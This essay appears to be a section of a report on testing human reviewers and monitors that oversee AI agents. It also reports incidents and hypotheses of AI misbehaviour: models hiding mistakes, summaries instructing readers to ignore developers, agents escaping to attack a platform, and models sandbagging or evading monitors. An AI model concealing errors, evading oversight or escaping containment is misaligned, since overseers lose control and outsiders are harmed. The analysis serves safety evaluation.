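An AI company could add invented dangerous actions to its reviewers' queue, after making sure that they can't run. Some would carry a flag, to measure how often reviewers act on correct flags. Others would be actions that the tool misses, to measure what reviewers find on their own. With 100 test cases, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way, unless only a few reviewers handle them all, in which case it is larger. The agent never sees these cases, so it can't adjust its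 behaviour to them.

Adding test cases to live work has its own problems. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, or assume that a real emergency is another test. They should treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test. Test cases also make apparent danger more common, which may keep reviewers alert. If so, the measured vigilance will apply only while the company keeps adding them. The tests can also include only dangers that their designers have thought of.

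### A trial for an agent monitor

Suppose a company has 200 people who review actions its AI agents propose to take on live systems, such as deleting data or sending files outside the company. Each person reviews about 200 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A new tool flags some actions as risky and gives a reason. Other software already blocks the most destructive actions and stays on for everyone.

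In a silent trial, the company chooses a threshold that would give each reviewer about one flag a day. At that threshold, the tool catches 80% of dangerous actions and about one flag in six is correct. A few reviewers then use the tool for two weeks so that the company can fix problems with the display. Finally, the company randomly assigns half of the 200 reviewers to see the flags for 40 working days and the other half to work without them. Each reviewer also receives 50 test cases, 40 that the tool flags and 10 that it misses.

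The main outcome is the share of test cases that reviewers stop. Real harm would be a better outcome, but it is too rare to compare. If a panel reread 5,000 approved actions from each group, it might find three dangerous ones in the group without flags and two in the group with them. Suppose the test cases give these results:

| Per 100 test cases | Stopped without flags | Stopped with flags |
|---|---|---|
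| 80 that the tool catches | 34 | 60 |
| 20 that the tool misses | 6 | 5 |
| All 100 | 40 | 65 |

Before the trial, the company set two main conditions for wider release. The confidence interval had to show an overall improvement of at least 10 percentage points and rule out a fall of more than 10 points in detection of the cases the tool misses. The company also limited how many additional safe actions reviewers could refuse, and required an explanation of every serious incident.

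The overall improvement is 25 points. If the correlation between one reviewer's decisions is 0.1, the confidence interval runs from about 20 to 30 points, so the tool easily meets the condition. On the cases the tool misses, detection falls from 30% to 25%, and the interval runs from a fall of just over 10 points to a slight rise, so the tool narrowly fails. It would pass with twice as many reviewers and the same results, so the company should extend the trial before deciding.

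The company has reason to hold back the tool, even though it helps so much overall, because the actions it misses may include new and especially dangerous ones, and the company needs to know whether reviewers have stopped looking for them. Reviewing the 10,000 test cases would take about 400 hours. The test cases would also make dangerous actions about seven times as common in the queue, so the company should keep adding test cases at the same rate after release.

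### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Test cases show how reviewers handle known dangers, but not how often a catastrophe will happen. Suppose that a company observes *n* independent trials without one. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

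After 10,000 trials without a catastrophe, the company can't rule out a catastrophe rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that people use a million times a day would cause 300 catastrophes a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take 3 million trials without a catastrophe.

These figures assume that observers notice every catastrophe. If they notice only 60%, the bound after 10,000 trials rises to 5 in 10,000. The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. If the company runs the same 100 tasks 100 times each, it may learn little more than it would from running each task once, which gives a bound of 3%.

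The best reply is to measure the steps that lead to a catastrophe. If an agent attempts a disastrous action once in 10,000 runs, a monitor misses 10% of attempts, and reviewers miss 10% of those, then one attempt gets through in every million runs. But this assumes that reviewers are as good at catching the attempts the monitor misses as they are at catching others. The Claude Code testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If reviewers caught only 5% of what the monitor missed, almost ten attempts would get through in every million runs.

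Smaller failures may also give warning of larger ones, but companies can't count on it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the milder one expected to precede it. No feasible number of failure-free trials is enough to establish safety against a catastrophe that has never happened and gives no warning.

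Other dangerous industries use a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A safety case can include engineering evidence, such as proof that an agent has no access to a dangerous system, as well as evidence from trials. It doesn't remove the uncertainty about unforeseen dangers.

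### Models change faster than studies

Vaccaro and colleagues note that large studies with people can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. They propose using results from older models to learn how benchmark scores relate to effects on people, then forecasting those effects for a new model. Companies would run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would be cheaper, but the relationship may not hold for a new model. In the British study of medical advice, even tests with simulated patients did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

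A company could run a permanent trial in which each new version of its oversight tool goes first to a randomly chosen group of reviewers. It could also agree in advance which changes need new evidence, as makers of medical devices do. A minor model update might require only new test cases, while a change in how the tool shows flags to reviewers would require a new test with people.

Finding enough users for a trial is rarely an obstacle. The Kenyan trial would have needed about 139,000 patients to detect a modest benefit, and ChatGPT had that many users every few minutes in 2025. But complacency and loss of skill may take months to develop, no matter how many people take part. The company may have replaced the model by the time researchers have measured these effects. No method fully solves this problem.

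### Hostile users

Patients don't try to evade a sepsis alert, but some people study an AI model's safeguards to defeat them. An average miss rate is a poor measure of the risk from such users because they can keep trying. If a tool misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes an account after five flagged attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, unless the attacker opens new accounts.

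Testers should therefore be free to try repeatedly and change their methods, and the company should report how much effort they needed to get through. Barnett and Thiergart stress that this testing works only if the testers are better than the attackers. They describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. The first result reflected the testers' methods more than the model's limits. A test in which nobody gets through offers little assurance against a government with more skill and money than the testers.

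### Models that react to monitoring

Unlike the kidneys in the Toronto trial, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well, or deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability. Companies can set traps by creating situations in which a model appears able to do harm unseen. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a trap can catch a misaligned model but can't prove that a model is aligned.

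*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models tried to conceal mistakes while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model also wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. These incidents show that a company can't rely on a model's own account of its work, though they don't show that the models were reacting to a monitor.

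Training a model to avoid flags can make the problem worse, because the flags may disappear only because the model has learned to evade the monitor. Penda faced a similar uncertainty when red alerts became less common, since clinicians could have improved either their care or their notes. A company can keep some monitors out of training and use them only as a check. It can also evaluate the model on real work, where the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But a model that behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to misbehave would pass all these tests, so the company would also have to limit what the model could do if it misbehaved.

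### Who bears the risk of a test

Patients in a clinical trial often consent and may benefit, but the owner of a computer that an AI agent attacks usually hasn't consented and doesn't benefit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents reached the internet in July and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI had not released these models and considered them to be at the research stage, but they were already undergoing a live test on outsiders.

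Companies can reduce the risk by testing agents on imitation websites, then letting staff use the agents for tasks they can undo, and only later allowing wider access. This works well for harms that grow with the number of users, but badly if a single agent could cause a disaster. In that case, even the smallest live study would be unsafe, and a company that can't reliably contain the agent should not run one.

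### More human review, or less?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, *BMJ*, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat human review as the final safeguard, as regulators and health bodies often do. In one example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, but rejecting it takes time to document and explain, and leaves the doctor liable if the tool was right.

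The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. Toro-Tobon objects that busy clinicians can't reliably catch the errors of complex systems, and that the policy shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. An AI company that asks users to approve every command may likewise shift the blame to them for damage they had little chance of preventing.

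Anthropic's test supports automation, since the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and software can check every action without getting tired. But users know what they meant by a request, and people may notice errors that an agent and its monitor share, especially if both use the same underlying model. People may also have performed poorly in the test partly because of how the job was set up. Coaching helped Penda halve the share of visits that clinicians left in red, but Anthropic's testers had no comparable support.

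The thyroid example suggests that the doctor shouldn't be the only safeguard, but it doesn't justify removing the doctor. Without a doctor, the AI tool's answer would stand in every case where the two would have disagreed, whether or not it was right. The main question is whether people catch enough of what the software misses to justify their time and the delay.

The evidence favours more automation for routine commands, because users approve almost all of them and seem to pay little attention. The case for improving human review is stronger for actions that are irreversible or depend on what the user wanted. Giving people fewer decisions won't be enough by itself, since participants in Yan's experiment who saw fewer prompts still approved nearly half of the overreach. A useful trial would compare automatic review alone with automatic review plus trained human reviewers for high-stakes actions,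 using cases the software is known to miss.

### Current stages and safety reviews

OpenAI already tests its models in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers research, use by staff and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI reviews the safety of each model and its safeguards before it lets the model advance from one stage to another. In research, models train without live internet access, and teams of models test the barriers by trying to escape. Before staff use a model more widely, OpenAI checks whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and examines the alerts from staff use, and outsiders test its most capable models.

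Staff use resembles a small live study, although employees may notice problems that ordinary users would miss. OpenAI gradually exposes more people to the model that its oversight tools monitor, whereas a hospital gradually exposes more people to the oversight tool itself. OpenAI should therefore review how well people respond to alerts as well as whether the monitors raise them.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That speed helps only if a person or an automatic rule gives the instruction promptly. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks before the July attack, and learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it days later. In September, by contrast, monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation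 of its most capable models until 1 October. Unannounced drills, timed from the first alert to the halt, would show which response is more typical.

### Checklists and incident reports

A reporting checklist would be the easiest thing to borrow. Companies could adapt DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early clinical studies, and report the versions of the model and monitor, the threshold, who the reviewers were, how often they acted on correct flags, and how evaluators looked for missed problems. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies of harmful uplift often have too few participants or no proper control group. A checklist would make these faults easier to see, though it wouldn't correct them.

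Some details of a study plan could help attackers get around a company's defences, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep the plans confidential and review them before data collection begins. Outsiders could then check whether a company changed the outcome it measured or its threshold after seeing the results.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no test was designed to catch. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal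 requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. Its separate framework for severe risks can go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI has added a voluntary procedure for disclosing incidents to the public. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases can take longer. The six incidents it disclosed in September 2026 included one from the previous October, so the new targets would be a large improvement. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed.

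Companies should report near misses, as British radiology departments do, because waiting for critical incidents wastes earlier warnings. They should also report how much activity they monitored. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be a rate of about one in 1,000 if there were 80,000 test runs, but about one in a million if there were 80 million. A low count may also mean that the monitors missed most incidents, so companies should publish the results of their test cases alongside it.
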